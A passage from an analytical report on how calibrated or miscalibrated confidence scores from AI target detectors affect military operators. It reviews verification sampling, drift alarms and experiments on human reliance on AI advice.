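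Pooling assumes that the crews are similar, so it will mislead a crew that differs from the rest. If a detector is failing in one foggy valley and only 2 of 10 boxes there are right, the pooled estimate is 18/30 = 0.60. That is three times the crew's own rate of 0.20, and this is the crew that most needs a warning. The brigade should therefore also look at each crew's raw count.

### Choosing which cases to verify

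An army that can verify only a few cases can choose those with scores near the threshold for acting, where the score matters most. Checking only the band around 0.90 in ten conditions takes about 1,380 cases instead of 6,900. Checking that band only in the condition a brigade is about to enter takes 138.

Randomly checking cases that crews left alone also fixes much of the problem caused by selective labels. In the example of 200 boxes, suppose the army picks 20 of the 100 neglected boxes at random, sends a drone for a closer look, and finds that 13 are hostile. The estimate for all 200 is then (95% + 65%) / 2 = 80%, with a margin of about 10 points. The 20 checks narrow the range from 50 points to about 20, whereas the same effort spent on 20 more strikes would have left it at roughly 50.

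The cases to check have to be chosen at random, or the army has to know each case's chance of being picked. Suppose an analyst checks 50 of the 100 boxes that scored near 0.90 last month and finds 40 right, then checks 50 of the other 1,900 and finds 20 right. Of the 100 boxes checked, 60% are right. But each checked box in the first group stands for 2 boxes and each in the second for 38, so the estimate for all 2,000 boxes is (80 + 760) / 2,000 = 42%.

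Deliberate searches for errors need even more care. The search for a classifier's confident mistakes, described in the last section, favoured cases that were likely to be wrong, so it can reveal a weakness but is a poor way to estimate how often the detector errs. Ji and colleagues published a method that chooses cases by how much the army would learn from them, updating its beliefs after each answer. In their tests, it reached a given level of certainty with fewer labels than random choice. The method assumes that the right answer for each case arrives before the next case is chosen, which a division at war often can't arrange.

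According to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023), a summary of an Army workshop, Heather Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology recommended that the military store data on how its AI behaves after deployment and share it across programmes. She compared this with the way American regulators follow medical devices after approval.

### Withdrawing a score

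When nobody can correct a score, the software can stop showing it. The simplest method is to list the conditions in which testers have checked the scores and hide scores in any others. The sensor's type, angle, location and date are usually known. Before the Air Force program processed any images, that information would have shown the change from an oblique to a near-vertical view that made it fail.

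Drift alarms cover changes that nobody listed. The software stores the pattern of scores or image features from a reference period, compares it with recent data, and raises an alarm if the difference is too large to be due to chance. If 20% of boxes normally score above 0.90, about 40 of the next 200 should, give or take 11, so a count of 60 would trigger the alarm.

Ankur Taly of Google described the weaknesses of these alarms at the same workshop. They work poorly when the software represents one input by many features, they can miss a change in how features vary together, and a large drift doesn't always change performance. He preferred to track how much each feature contributes to the model's outputs, so that drift in a feature the model ignores raises no alarm. In the example, 60 high scores could mean that the detector is failing, or that the unit has met an armoured column and every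 score is right. The absence of an alarm doesn't show that the scores are right either. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that neither operators nor current systems can consistently spot a targeting algorithm's confident errors in real time. It offers no measurements to support this, but the cloud tests are consistent with the claim for alarms based on scores.

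Verified outcomes make a better alarm, and a small number of them is enough. For example, the software could withdraw the score if five or more of ten verified boxes with a score of 0.90 are wrong.

| True rate behind the displayed 0.90 | Chance that ten cases trigger withdrawal |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 3% |
| 0.60 | 37% |
| 0.25 | 98% |

A failure like the one Simpson described would almost certainly have shown up within ten verified missiles, but a fall from 0.90 to 0.80 would usually go unnoticed in so few cases. False alarms also add up, since a good detector that faces this test 100 times has about a 15% chance of failing at least once. Ten cases can therefore justify withdrawing a score, but restoring it takes closer to 138.

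In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis alerts because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was raising false alarms. A later count across 24 American hospitals showed that alerts rose by more than 40% in the first weeks of the pandemic, while the number of patients fell by about a third. Michigan's staff could see that something was wrong, and the hospital had a committee with the authority to act. A detector can mislabel trucks without operators noticing, and an army would have to decide in advance who may withdraw its scores during an operation.

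Prediction sets that adjust after each outcome are also limited by the shortage of known outcomes. When a score is hidden from operators, the software still uses it to decide which boxes to draw. The display should therefore show a notice that the score has been withdrawn, and the developer has to choose whether to show every box, show none, or keep a cut-off that no longer has a known meaning.

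## Controlled experiments with wrong scores

The calculations so far apply only to operators who take the score at face value or know how to correct it, and real people may do neither. To find out what people do, researchers give them a task and an AI adviser, then change the displayed confidence without changing the adviser's answers. In most of these experiments, participants answer first, see the AI's answer and its score, and may then change their answer. Researchers call it misuse when a participant accepts wrong advice and disuse when a participant rejects correct advice.

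### Scores ten points too high or too low

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, asked 126 people recruited online to say whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone got 65% right. The AI was a script that named the right city on 21 of the 30 main tasks (70%). Three groups of 42 people saw confidence scores that averaged 60%, 70% and 80% respectively, with individual scores within 15 points of the group's average. Nobody in this experiment learned the right answers.

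| Average score shown | Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |

Both kinds of wrong score cut the benefit of the advice by roughly 40%. The misuse and disuse rates are harder to interpret. Disuse covers every task where the AI was right and the person didn't switch, including tasks where the person had already picked the right city. Misuse can't be a share of all 30 tasks, because the AI was wrong on only nine of them. But the published rates are enough to estimate how many tasks the average person gained and lost by changing answers. The table includes a second experiment, in which the researchers told another 126 people whether the scores were too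 high, too low or about right.

| Average score shown | Told about the error | Tasks gained from right advice | Tasks lost to wrong advice | Net gain out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | no | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| 70% | no | 5.7 | 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 80% | no | 5.6 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| 60% | yes | 4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 70% | yes (told it was accurate) | 5.7 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 80% | yes | 4.1 | 1.7 | 2.4 |

Without a warning, scores that were too high led people to accept more wrong advice than accurate scores did, but no more right advice. With scores that were too low, people accepted right advice on about two fewer tasks than with accurate scores. If people started out wrong on 35% of the tasks where the AI was right, as they did when working alone, they turned down right advice about a quarter of the time with accurate scores and about half the time with low ones.

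These results fit the theory that a wrong score does harm when the error moves it across the threshold for acting, which here is how sure a person is of his own answer. Someone who is 75% sure will keep his answer against a score of 70% and give it up against a score of 80%. The AI was barely better than the people it advised. Following it on every task would have gained them only about 5 points, so even the groups with wrong scores gained slightly more by choosing which advice to take.

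Li and colleagues called the 70% scores calibrated because their average matched the AI's accuracy. This is a weaker condition than the earlier definition, which requires answers scored 85% to be right more often than answers scored 55%. The experiment therefore tests the effect of shifting all the scores up or down, and a uniformly overconfident detector's scores are shifted up in the same way.

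### Telling people that the score is wrong

Li and colleagues asked people, after ten practice tasks, whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. Of the 42 people who saw inflated scores, 11 (26%) called it overconfident. Of those who saw scores that were too low, 12 called it underconfident. Random guessing would have been right a third of the time, so people did no better than chance. Most thought the scores were appropriate.

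Participants had little evidence for judging the scores, because the practice tasks came without the right answers. Even with the answers, ten tasks would have been too few. Getting seven out of ten right wouldn't prove that an AI with 80% scores was overconfident, because an AI whose 80% scores are accurate will still get seven or fewer right about a third of the time.

In the second experiment, the researchers told people about the error before the practice tasks, gave them the right answer after each one, and reported the AI's accuracy at the end. This time, 74% of those with inflated scores recognised the overconfidence, but this figure mostly measures whether people remembered or believed the notice.

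The warning halved the number of tasks lost to wrong advice, from 3.5 to 1.7. But it also reduced the number gained from right advice, from 5.6 to 4.1, so the net gain hardly changed. Learning that the scores were unreliable also lowered people's trust in the AI's predictions, from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, although the predictions were as accurate as before.

The notice's wording may have contributed. To explain overconfidence, it gave the example of an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one. A notice giving the true size of the error might have done less damage. But a developer who knows that the scores run ten points high can lower them before showing them. In the second experiment, people shown accurate scores gained 12.5 points, while those shown inflated scores and a warning gained 8.0.

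Withdrawing a score and telling operators that it is unreliable could also lead them to reject good labels. Li and colleagues consider hiding the score an option, but argue that doing so loses the benefit of showing uncertainty. They didn't test a group without scores, so their results don't show whether a wrong score is worse than none.

### Labels that matched the answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People in a pilot study solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone. A scripted AI gave the right answer to ten puzzles and labeled every answer as high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 points on the eight puzzles whose labels the researchers called calibrated, but by 2 points on the seven they called miscalibrated. The other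 five had medium labels.

The definition of "calibrated" explains much of this difference. Fregosi and colleagues called a label calibrated if it showed high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. Such labels have perfect discrimination, which no real detector achieves. On the "miscalibrated" puzzles the labels were reversed, so high confidence always meant a wrong answer.

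The puzzle experiment's definition of miscalibration can apply even to calibrated scores. For another experiment, reported in *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) selected 20 cases so that predictions with scores averaging 0.60 were right on 6 cases out of 10 and those with scores averaging 0.90 were right on 9 out of 10. These scores are calibrated, but the puzzle experiment's definition would count 7 of the 20 as miscalibrated, because six right answers had low scores and one wrong answer had a high score.

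If each matching case brought a gain of 20 points and each mismatched case 2, Ma's calibrated set would bring

0.65 × 20 + 0.35 × 2 = 13.7 points

If the AI were overconfident, so that only 7 of the 10 high-scoring answers were right, 11 of the 20 cases would still match and the gain would be 11.9 points. By this estimate, fairly serious overconfidence reduces the gain by about 2 points instead of 18. The estimate is crude, since the gain on a logic puzzle may not carry over to other cases, but it shows how much the design inflates the contrast.

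Differences between the puzzles may account for some of the rest. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, and the two kinds of label appeared on different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend random ordering and probabilistic calibration in future studies.

Their experiment is better evidence that confident labels persuade people, whether or not the answer is right. When people began with the right answer and the AI gave a wrong one, roughly one in eight gave up the right answer if the confidence label was low, and nearly one in three if it was high. When people began with a wrong answer and the AI gave the right one, more than four fifths still ended up wrong if the label was low, and a little over a third if it was high. They report these as effects of miscalibration on automation bias and on its opposite,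 conservatism bias. But a wrong answer with a "miscalibrated" label is the same as a wrong answer with a high label, and the automation bias figures for the two are identical.

### When an accurate score doesn't help

Accurate scores can also fail to improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was 83% to 84% accurate, and its scores matched the outcomes very well. The display showed the scores as frequencies, such as "correct 8 times out of 10". People trusted the model more when its score was higher, even when they had to hand over the decision without seeing its answer. But the scores alone did not make the final decisions more accurate.

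Zhang and colleagues suggest that the benefit of showing a score depends on whether people know something that makes up for the model's errors. Suppose the model scores 20 cases out of 100 at 0.60 and is right on 12 of them. A sensible person would judge those 20 himself. If the same missing facts make the cases hard for him too, and he also gets 12 right, overall accuracy doesn't change. If he gets 16 right, accuracy over all 100 cases rises by 4 points. A crew that knows which road friendly vehicles are using could therefore benefit more from a score than an analyst who has only the image. The experiment had only nine people in each of eight combinations of conditions, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

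Ma and colleagues found much the same in a study of 94 people doing a similar income task. Fifty saw the model's scores and 44 saw only its answers. The scores made no significant difference to accuracy. People who saw them accepted less wrong advice but also rejected more right advice, as Li's participants did after the warning.

Part of the reason is how people judge their own answers. Ma and colleagues asked participants how sure they were before showing them any advice, then measured how far that confidence was from their accuracy (the ECE). Participants with a larger gap accepted more wrong advice (a correlation of 0.34) and rejected more right advice (0.40). *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that each extra point of prior confidence lowered the odds of adopting conflicting advice by about 42%. Its participants knew that the AI had been right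 about 76% of the time, but their own accuracy reached only about 50% after they saw its answers. An operator who is wrongly sure of his own answer may therefore dismiss the AI's score even when that score is good.

*As Confidence Aligns*, a 2025 experiment with 120 decisions per person, found that people's confidence in their own answers drifted towards the AI's displayed confidence. The drift didn't depend on how accurate people were, and some of it remained when they went back to working alone. Telling them the right answers during the task reduced it. If the same happens in a turret, a crew that has spent weeks with inflated scores may stay overconfident after the software stops showing them.

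### Training people to judge themselves

If people's misplaced confidence in themselves is part of the problem, training might correct it. Ma and colleagues compared three ways to do this with 241 people who worked without an AI. Some had to explain why their answer might be wrong before they stated their confidence. Others bet coins on their answers. A third group first did 20 practice cases, with the right answer after each and a summary of how often they had been overconfident or underconfident.

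The explaining, betting and feedback groups were all more accurate than people who got no help. Explaining and feedback also brought people's confidence closer to their accuracy, but betting did not. People found explaining the most tiring. Those who got no help rated their own confidence as more appropriate than the explaining and feedback groups did, although their confidence was the least accurate. Operators' opinions of their own judgement are therefore a poor way to decide who needs training.

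The researchers then gave the feedback training to 57 of 117 new participants before they worked with an AI that showed calibrated scores. When trained people disagreed with the AI, they more often went with whichever side was more confident. They rejected correct advice less often but accepted wrong advice about as often as before, and their final answers were more accurate than the untrained group's. Some of that improvement came from the extra practice cases, because trained people were already more accurate before they saw the AI's answers.

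When the AI was wrong with a high score or right with a low one, people who had received the training made more errors than those who had not, because they followed the score more closely. Ma and colleagues therefore advise checking the AI's calibration before training its users. If an army taught crews to weigh their own confidence against the displayed score and then gave them a detector that is overconfident in snow, the training could make their decisions worse.

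### Scores made wrong on purpose

If people give good advice too little weight, a display could compensate by showing scores that are too high. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, tried this on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and predicting income. Each task had 32 questions with two possible answers. The advice was the average answer of earlier participants, which the researchers used in place of a model. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly calibrated, with an ECE of 0.074.

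People changed their response to this advice only about half the time. Depending on the task, they were 64% to 73% accurate before they saw it and 74% to 77% afterwards. They would probably have done better by following it every time.

Vodrahalli and colleagues trained a small neural network on these responses to predict how a person would react to a given score. They then looked for the adjustment to the scores that would make the predicted final answers most accurate. Like Platt scaling, the adjustment multiplies the log-odds of the original score (the logarithm of the odds that the advice is right) by α and adds β. With α = 1 and β = 0, the score stays the same. With α = 1 and β = 1, a score of 0.60 becomes 0.80, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.96, and no score is lower than 0.73. The adjustment never changes the recommended answer. They report that, in tests with new participants on the four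 tasks, showing the AI as more confident than it was improved people's final answers, judged by accuracy and confidence.

This result seems to contradict Li and colleagues, whose inflated scores did harm. One likely reason is that the advice in Vodrahalli and colleagues' study was 7 to 16 points more accurate than the people receiving it, while Li's AI was only about 5 points more accurate. Persuading people to follow advice helps when the advice is much better than their own judgment. Vodrahalli and colleagues also fitted their change to how people had responded, whereas Li and colleagues only shifted the average.

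An army would have trouble keeping those conditions in place. The right amount of inflation depends on how accurate the detector is and how its users respond, and both can change. If snow cuts the detector's accuracy below the crew's, the inflated scores will push the crew to rely on the detector when their own judgment is better. Even in good conditions, inflated scores cause trouble when one kind of error is worse than the other. With a threshold of 0.9 and the constants above, a box that is hostile 80% of the time would show 0.92, and a crew that trusted the display would act when they should hold back.

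Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their altered scores can mislead users and say their methods are not suitable for practical use. Their participants never learned which answers were right, so they could not discover that the scores were inflated. Operators who did discover it might also distrust the detector's labels, as Li's participants did. Calibrating the scores separately for each level of the operator's confidence, as described earlier, has the same aim but keeps the displayed scores accurate.

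### Learning to discount a score

Operators who use a detector for months might learn to correct its scores themselves. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people over 50 trials. In each trial, people saw moving dots for a second, then the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, with its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and found out immediately. The dot counts were equal, so the score was the only useful information. The AI was right half the time.

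| Scores | Accuracy, first 10 trials | Accuracy, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People who saw inflated scores started out believing 62% of the wrong answers and ended up believing 19%. Li and Steyvers describe the change with a model in which

log-odds that a person thinks the AI is right = b + w × log-odds of the displayed score

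A person's general trust in the AI is b, and w is how strongly they respond to the score. At the start, b was about 0.6 and w about 0.7, so people who saw a score of 60% were about 70% sure that the AI was right. After 50 trials with inflated scores, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so people who saw the same score were only about 30% sure. A wrong answer with a high score lowered b faster than a right answer raised it.

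The task was easier than the one a crew faces because the scores separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly. A person who knew the best cut-off could have been right 97% of the time. In the inflated version that cut-off was about 75%, so people had to learn that answers above it were right and answers below it were wrong. This is quite different from learning that a score of 0.90 means an 80% chance of being right. Even the scores centred on 50% weren't calibrated, since the experiment's settings imply that an answer displayed at 60% was right about 96% of the time.

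An error like the one in Li's city experiment, where scores averaged 80% but accuracy was 70%, would take much longer to learn. By the formula in the previous section, a person needs about 81 verified cases to measure a true rate near 0.70 to within 10 points, and few crews will see that many verified outcomes. Li and Steyvers note that delayed or missing feedback would make learning harder. Their participants also had no opinion of their own to weigh against the score, and nobody tested whether they remembered the lesson the next day.

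Many people did not learn to use reversed scores. In the group shown them, 44% were still right no more than 60% of the time in the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Most of these people ended up ignoring the score instead of learning to read it backwards. An opponent who altered images so that wrong labels got the highest scores would create the same situation, and could stop whenever crews began to adapt.

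### Lay participants, small stakes and short sessions

Most of these people were volunteers recruited online, and they judged photographs, puzzles or census records. Li and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and kept the AI's accuracy the same, so the displayed scores almost certainly raised the rate of switching from 57% to 70%. There is no obvious reason why soldiers would be unaffected, but the size of the effect could differ, since it depends on how much better the AI is than the person and how confident the person is in their own judgment.

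A session of 9 to 25 minutes can't show what happens after months of use. A crew that has seen only correct boxes for a week, for example, may stop checking. A short session also has to include many errors to produce enough data. The AI was wrong on 30% of the tasks in the city experiment and on half of them in the puzzle and dot experiments, which gave people frequent reasons to doubt it. A detector that is right 97% of the time would make about one error in 30 tasks.

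Participants in most of the experiments also had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice, without the time pressure of combat. A gunner's display may draw the box before he has formed a view. Ma and colleagues note that requiring an independent judgement first may not suit decisions that people make in one step for speed. Answering first may have protected participants from some bad advice, in which case the experiments understate misuse by gunners.

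The stakes determine how probable an answer must be before it is worth acting on. Zhang and colleagues paid 5 cents for a right answer and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one, so people earned most by choosing whichever answer was likelier, which set the threshold at 0.5. Li and Steyvers paid one cent for each right answer, which has the same effect. Li and colleagues expect that people in military or medical settings would be more cautious and might respond differently to wrong scores. That could mean less misuse and more disuse, but a payment scheme that treats both kinds of mistake alike can't test it. To test whether people hold back at a displayed 0.85 when the threshold is 0.9, an experiment would have to penalize a wrong decision to act nine times as heavily as a missed target.

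## Experiments with military tasks and personnel

Much legal and ethical writing on military AI assumes that operators will defer to the machine. A gunner who sees "tank, 95%", for example, would fire because of the score. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, give two reasons why people expect this. Operators save mental effort by accepting a ready-made answer, and they can share the blame with the software if things go badly. Both would produce automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of checking for oneself.

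In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) objects that scholars often make this claim about targeting without empirical evidence and overlook algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on machines when the stakes are high. He co-wrote a study that found such aversion, so he has a stake in the argument. But until recently few experiments used military tasks or personnel, and most of those didn't show a confidence score.

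### Accurate labels in a vehicle task

Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not*, had 131 students choose between two uninhabited vehicles for each of 200 missions. The better vehicle depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could discover it, and conditions such as rain along the route. A program recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. Students had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and then learned the right answer.

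Sixty-seven of the students also saw a label describing the program as "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The researchers told them that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and the advice was right at those rates, so the labels were calibrated. The other 64 students saw no label.

The labels made no overall difference to accuracy, decision time, workload or trust, although students paid attention to them. When the program was only somewhat confident, students rejected more of both its wrong and its right advice. They took longer and found the work harder, but were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

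One possible reason is that both confidence levels were above the cost threshold, which is 50% when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. A student who always followed the program would be right 75% of the time. A student who rejected every "somewhat confident" recommendation would be right only 65% of the time, because 60% of those recommendations were correct.

Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with a 2006 study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft. The advice in that study was right 89% of the time at high confidence and 25% at low confidence. If the two levels came up equally often, rejecting all the low-confidence advice would raise accuracy from 57% to 82%. Pilots who saw the confidence information followed wrong advice less often than pilots who knew only the system's overall reliability.

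The students could have gained from the labels only by judging the doubtful cases better than the program did, as with the income predictions described earlier. They slowed down on the doubtful cases but didn't get more of them right. In the same experiment, a display showing how the program had scored each vehicle improved their decisions but also made them more inclined to agree with the program.

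Tatasciore and colleagues point out that graded warnings helped in earlier studies where people did two tasks at once. Labels may therefore help a busy crew more than a student with one task. The experiment tested only accurate labels, so it doesn't show the effect of inflated ones.

### Soldiers with a threat estimate

Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024), in *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, tested 36 active-duty US soldiers in virtual reality and analysed data from 29, excluding seven who felt unwell, performed very poorly, left incomplete data or became drowsy. In each trial a figure in uniform walked towards the soldier along a city street, starting 50 or 75 metres away. The soldier had to identify it as friend or enemy from its camouflage pattern while also watching the windows for a civilian.

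A box always surrounded the figure. In two of the three blocks of trials, the display added an estimate of how likely the figure was to be an enemy, from 0 to 100. The estimate appeared either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots. It changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the figure came closer. Soldiers answered in 3.3 seconds on average.

The researchers expected the estimate to reduce errors and the dots to work best, but they found little evidence of either. The estimate seemed to change which errors soldiers made with distant figures. The table gives the estimated error rates for figures whose camouflage was a pure friendly or enemy pattern, not a blend.

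| Distance and display | Wrong when the soldier said "enemy" | Wrong when the soldier said "friendly" |
|---|---|---|
| Near, box only | 10% | 34% |
| Near, bar | 10% | 27% |
| Near, dots | 5% | 28% |
| Far, box only | 18% | 38% |
| Far, bar | 39% | 39% |
| Far, dots | 33% | 37% |

With the box alone, soldiers were cautious about saying "enemy", and were wrong less often when they said it than when they said "friendly". Gardony and colleagues attribute this to training that teaches soldiers to avoid shooting their own side. The caution persisted for near figures on all three displays, but disappeared for distant figures when the display included either estimate, the dots or the bar. If calling a friend an enemy counts as a loss of 9, the average loss for each distant figure called "enemy" rises from about 1.6 with the box alone to 3.0 with the dots and 3.5 with the bar. Errors among the figures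 called "friendly" hardly changed, so they did not offset this increase.

These figures are uncertain. For distant figures called "enemy", the error rate could plausibly be 6% to 34% with the box alone and 20% to 47% with the dots, so the ranges overlap. The published range for the bar is 1% to 22%, which must be a misprint because it excludes the 39% estimate. The main comparison was between "enemy" and "friendly" answers on the same display, which is weaker evidence about the difference between displays.

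Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers trust the software more when they can't see well. That would be reasonable if the software identified figures better than they did, but its estimate was least accurate when the figure was far away. At a brisk walk, a figure covers only about five or six metres in 3.3 seconds, so most answers about distant figures came before the estimate had improved much. The paper doesn't report how often figures shown at 80%, for example, were enemies, so the harm could have come from a poor estimate or from soldiers misreading a good one.

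### Probabilities on a tactical map

Commanders may see target probabilities on a map instead of through a sight. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* (2025) describes a trial in which users saw the probable identities of detected targets on the Tactical Awareness Kit, a map display. A battle simulator supplied the targets, and the researchers paused the simulation at decision points to assess users' understanding of the situation.

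One design printed the probabilities in a label beside each target. The other showed a dot, and users had to hold the pointer over it to see the numbers. Users of the label had a better understanding, partly because they didn't have to do anything to see the probabilities. The researchers acknowledge that they had few users and tested only two designs. The trial compared ways of presenting a probability, so it doesn't show what happens when the probability is wrong.

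### Officers in training

The remaining studies tested whether military personnel rely on AI advice but didn't show them a numerical score. Dobos and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger approached friendly troops. The trainees controlled a simulated remote gun and had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips had correct or incorrect labels like those object-recognition software produces, and others had no labels.

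The labels made no statistically significant difference to how often trainees made the right decision. The object the stranger carried mattered much more. In one set of clips, trainees made far fewer right decisions when he held a camera than when he held a rifle, and a correct label didn't noticeably help. But the experiment could have missed a modest effect. An increase in the share of right decisions from 50% to 60% would have been only about twice the smallest standard error in the results. Dobos and colleagues had also told the trainees that labels could be wrong, which may have led some to ignore the labels.

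In the study by Kahn and colleagues, 236 West Point cadets had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail. After answering, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

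"Confidence" in this experiment described how thoroughly the adviser had been tested. A high-confidence adviser had undergone extensive testing for the task, and a low-confidence one was still being tested. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for the high-confidence adviser, while the public responded about equally to both. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets' trust is better calibrated. But the experiment made right and wrong advice equally common for both kinds of adviser, so the description didn't indicate whether the advice was right. Cadets who relied on the description were responding sensibly to what they had been told, but doing so didn't help them in this experiment.

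The researchers measured reliance on AI advice in the easier rounds, where people could check the answer against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice ("automation bias") | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow right advice ("algorithm aversion") | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Results from trials with wrong advice suggest that the cadets deferred to the AI less than the public did. Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8% of cadets' answers and 18% of the public's in these trials were wrong because they followed the AI, after adjusting for differences between the two groups. The estimates exclude the roughly half of trials in which the advice was right, since following it could not cause an error.

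The aversion figures are harder to interpret. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 trials, close to the 516 in the table. The count therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The advice would have been right in about 258 trials, and the study counts 229 of these as aversion. Cadets had been right 77% of the time during practice, so in most of the 229 trials the cadet had probably already chosen the right answer and had nothing to change.

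A rough correction assumes that cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time. On that assumption, they started out wrong on about 59 of the 258 trials with right advice, switched on 29 of those and kept a wrong answer on 30. On the 199 trials with wrong advice, they gave up a right answer about 20 times. Cadets would have refused right advice about half the time when they needed it, and accepted wrong advice about one time in ten when it contradicted a right answer. They were still more inclined to keep their own answer than to defer, but the two kinds of error were far closer in number than 44% and 4% suggest.

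Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the cadets' lower automation bias, but the study can't establish that because the cadets also knew more about AI, came from one country and took the test three years later. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, so the experiment couldn't measure the other form of automation bias, failing to act when the machine gives no alert.

### Experienced personnel and AI targets

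The largest study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler, in the Journal of Conflict Resolution. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers built a close replica of an AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

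Neither account mentions a confidence score. The NZ Herald reports that Israel's Lavender system gives a percentage for how likely a person is to belong to a militant group, but that doesn't establish what the replica showed. The published descriptions are about the source of the intelligence. The project plan, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes a survey in which participants assess targets proposed by an AI or by human analysts.

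People who prefer human intelligence can still defer to AI a good deal. If participants approved 85% of strikes proposed by officers and 80% of those proposed by the AI, the experiment would show aversion to AI even though participants approved most of its proposals. Whether 80% is too high depends on how many of the targets were valid. Reports that Israeli operators approved real targets in as little as 20 seconds could therefore be true even if those operators preferred human intelligence, although Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on this point was probably wrong.

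Experienced operators can also fail to notice how reliable a system is. In *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Wilson, Long and colleagues gave 22 operators of unmanned aircraft a target-detection aid in the US Army's simulator. The aid was 90% accurate for one group and 70% accurate for the other, and operators had to verify each alert. The difference in accuracy was meant to create two levels of trust for use in later studies, but it did not reliably do so. The most tired operators distinguished most sharply between the good aid and the poor one, a surprising result that may be due to chance in so small a sample.

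Disuse of automation by trained people can also be dangerous. Wilson and colleagues mention Army drone operators who reject a highly reliable automatic landing system and land by hand, which requires a long checklist and increases the risk of error. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

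### The missing experiment

The table shows what each study told people about the software's reliability and what the researchers changed.

| Study | Participants | Information about reliability | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatasciore and colleagues | 131 students | Accurate verbal labels | Labels shown or hidden |
| Gardony and colleagues | 36 soldiers | Moving threat estimate | Bar, dots or neither |
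| *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness* | Small sample | Probabilities of target identity | Label, or dot with pointer |
| Dobos and colleagues | 81 trainee officers | Warning that labels could be wrong | Right, wrong or no labels |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets | Description of the adviser's testing | Adviser, description, right or wrong advice |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 Israeli personnel | No score mentioned | AI or human source, amount of detail |
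| Wilson and colleagues | 22 drone operators | No score mentioned | Accuracy of the aid |

None of these studies is known to have varied the calibration of a score shown to trained crews under time pressure. Gardony and colleagues came closest. They had soldiers make quick decisions with a probability on the display, but varied only how the probability looked. The civilian experiments described earlier did vary calibration, but their participants had no military training and little at stake.

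The results also do not refute the claim that operators defer. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The advice was right half the time in the West Point study and three quarters of the time in the vehicle study, so participants often had reason to doubt it, as did those in the civilian experiments.

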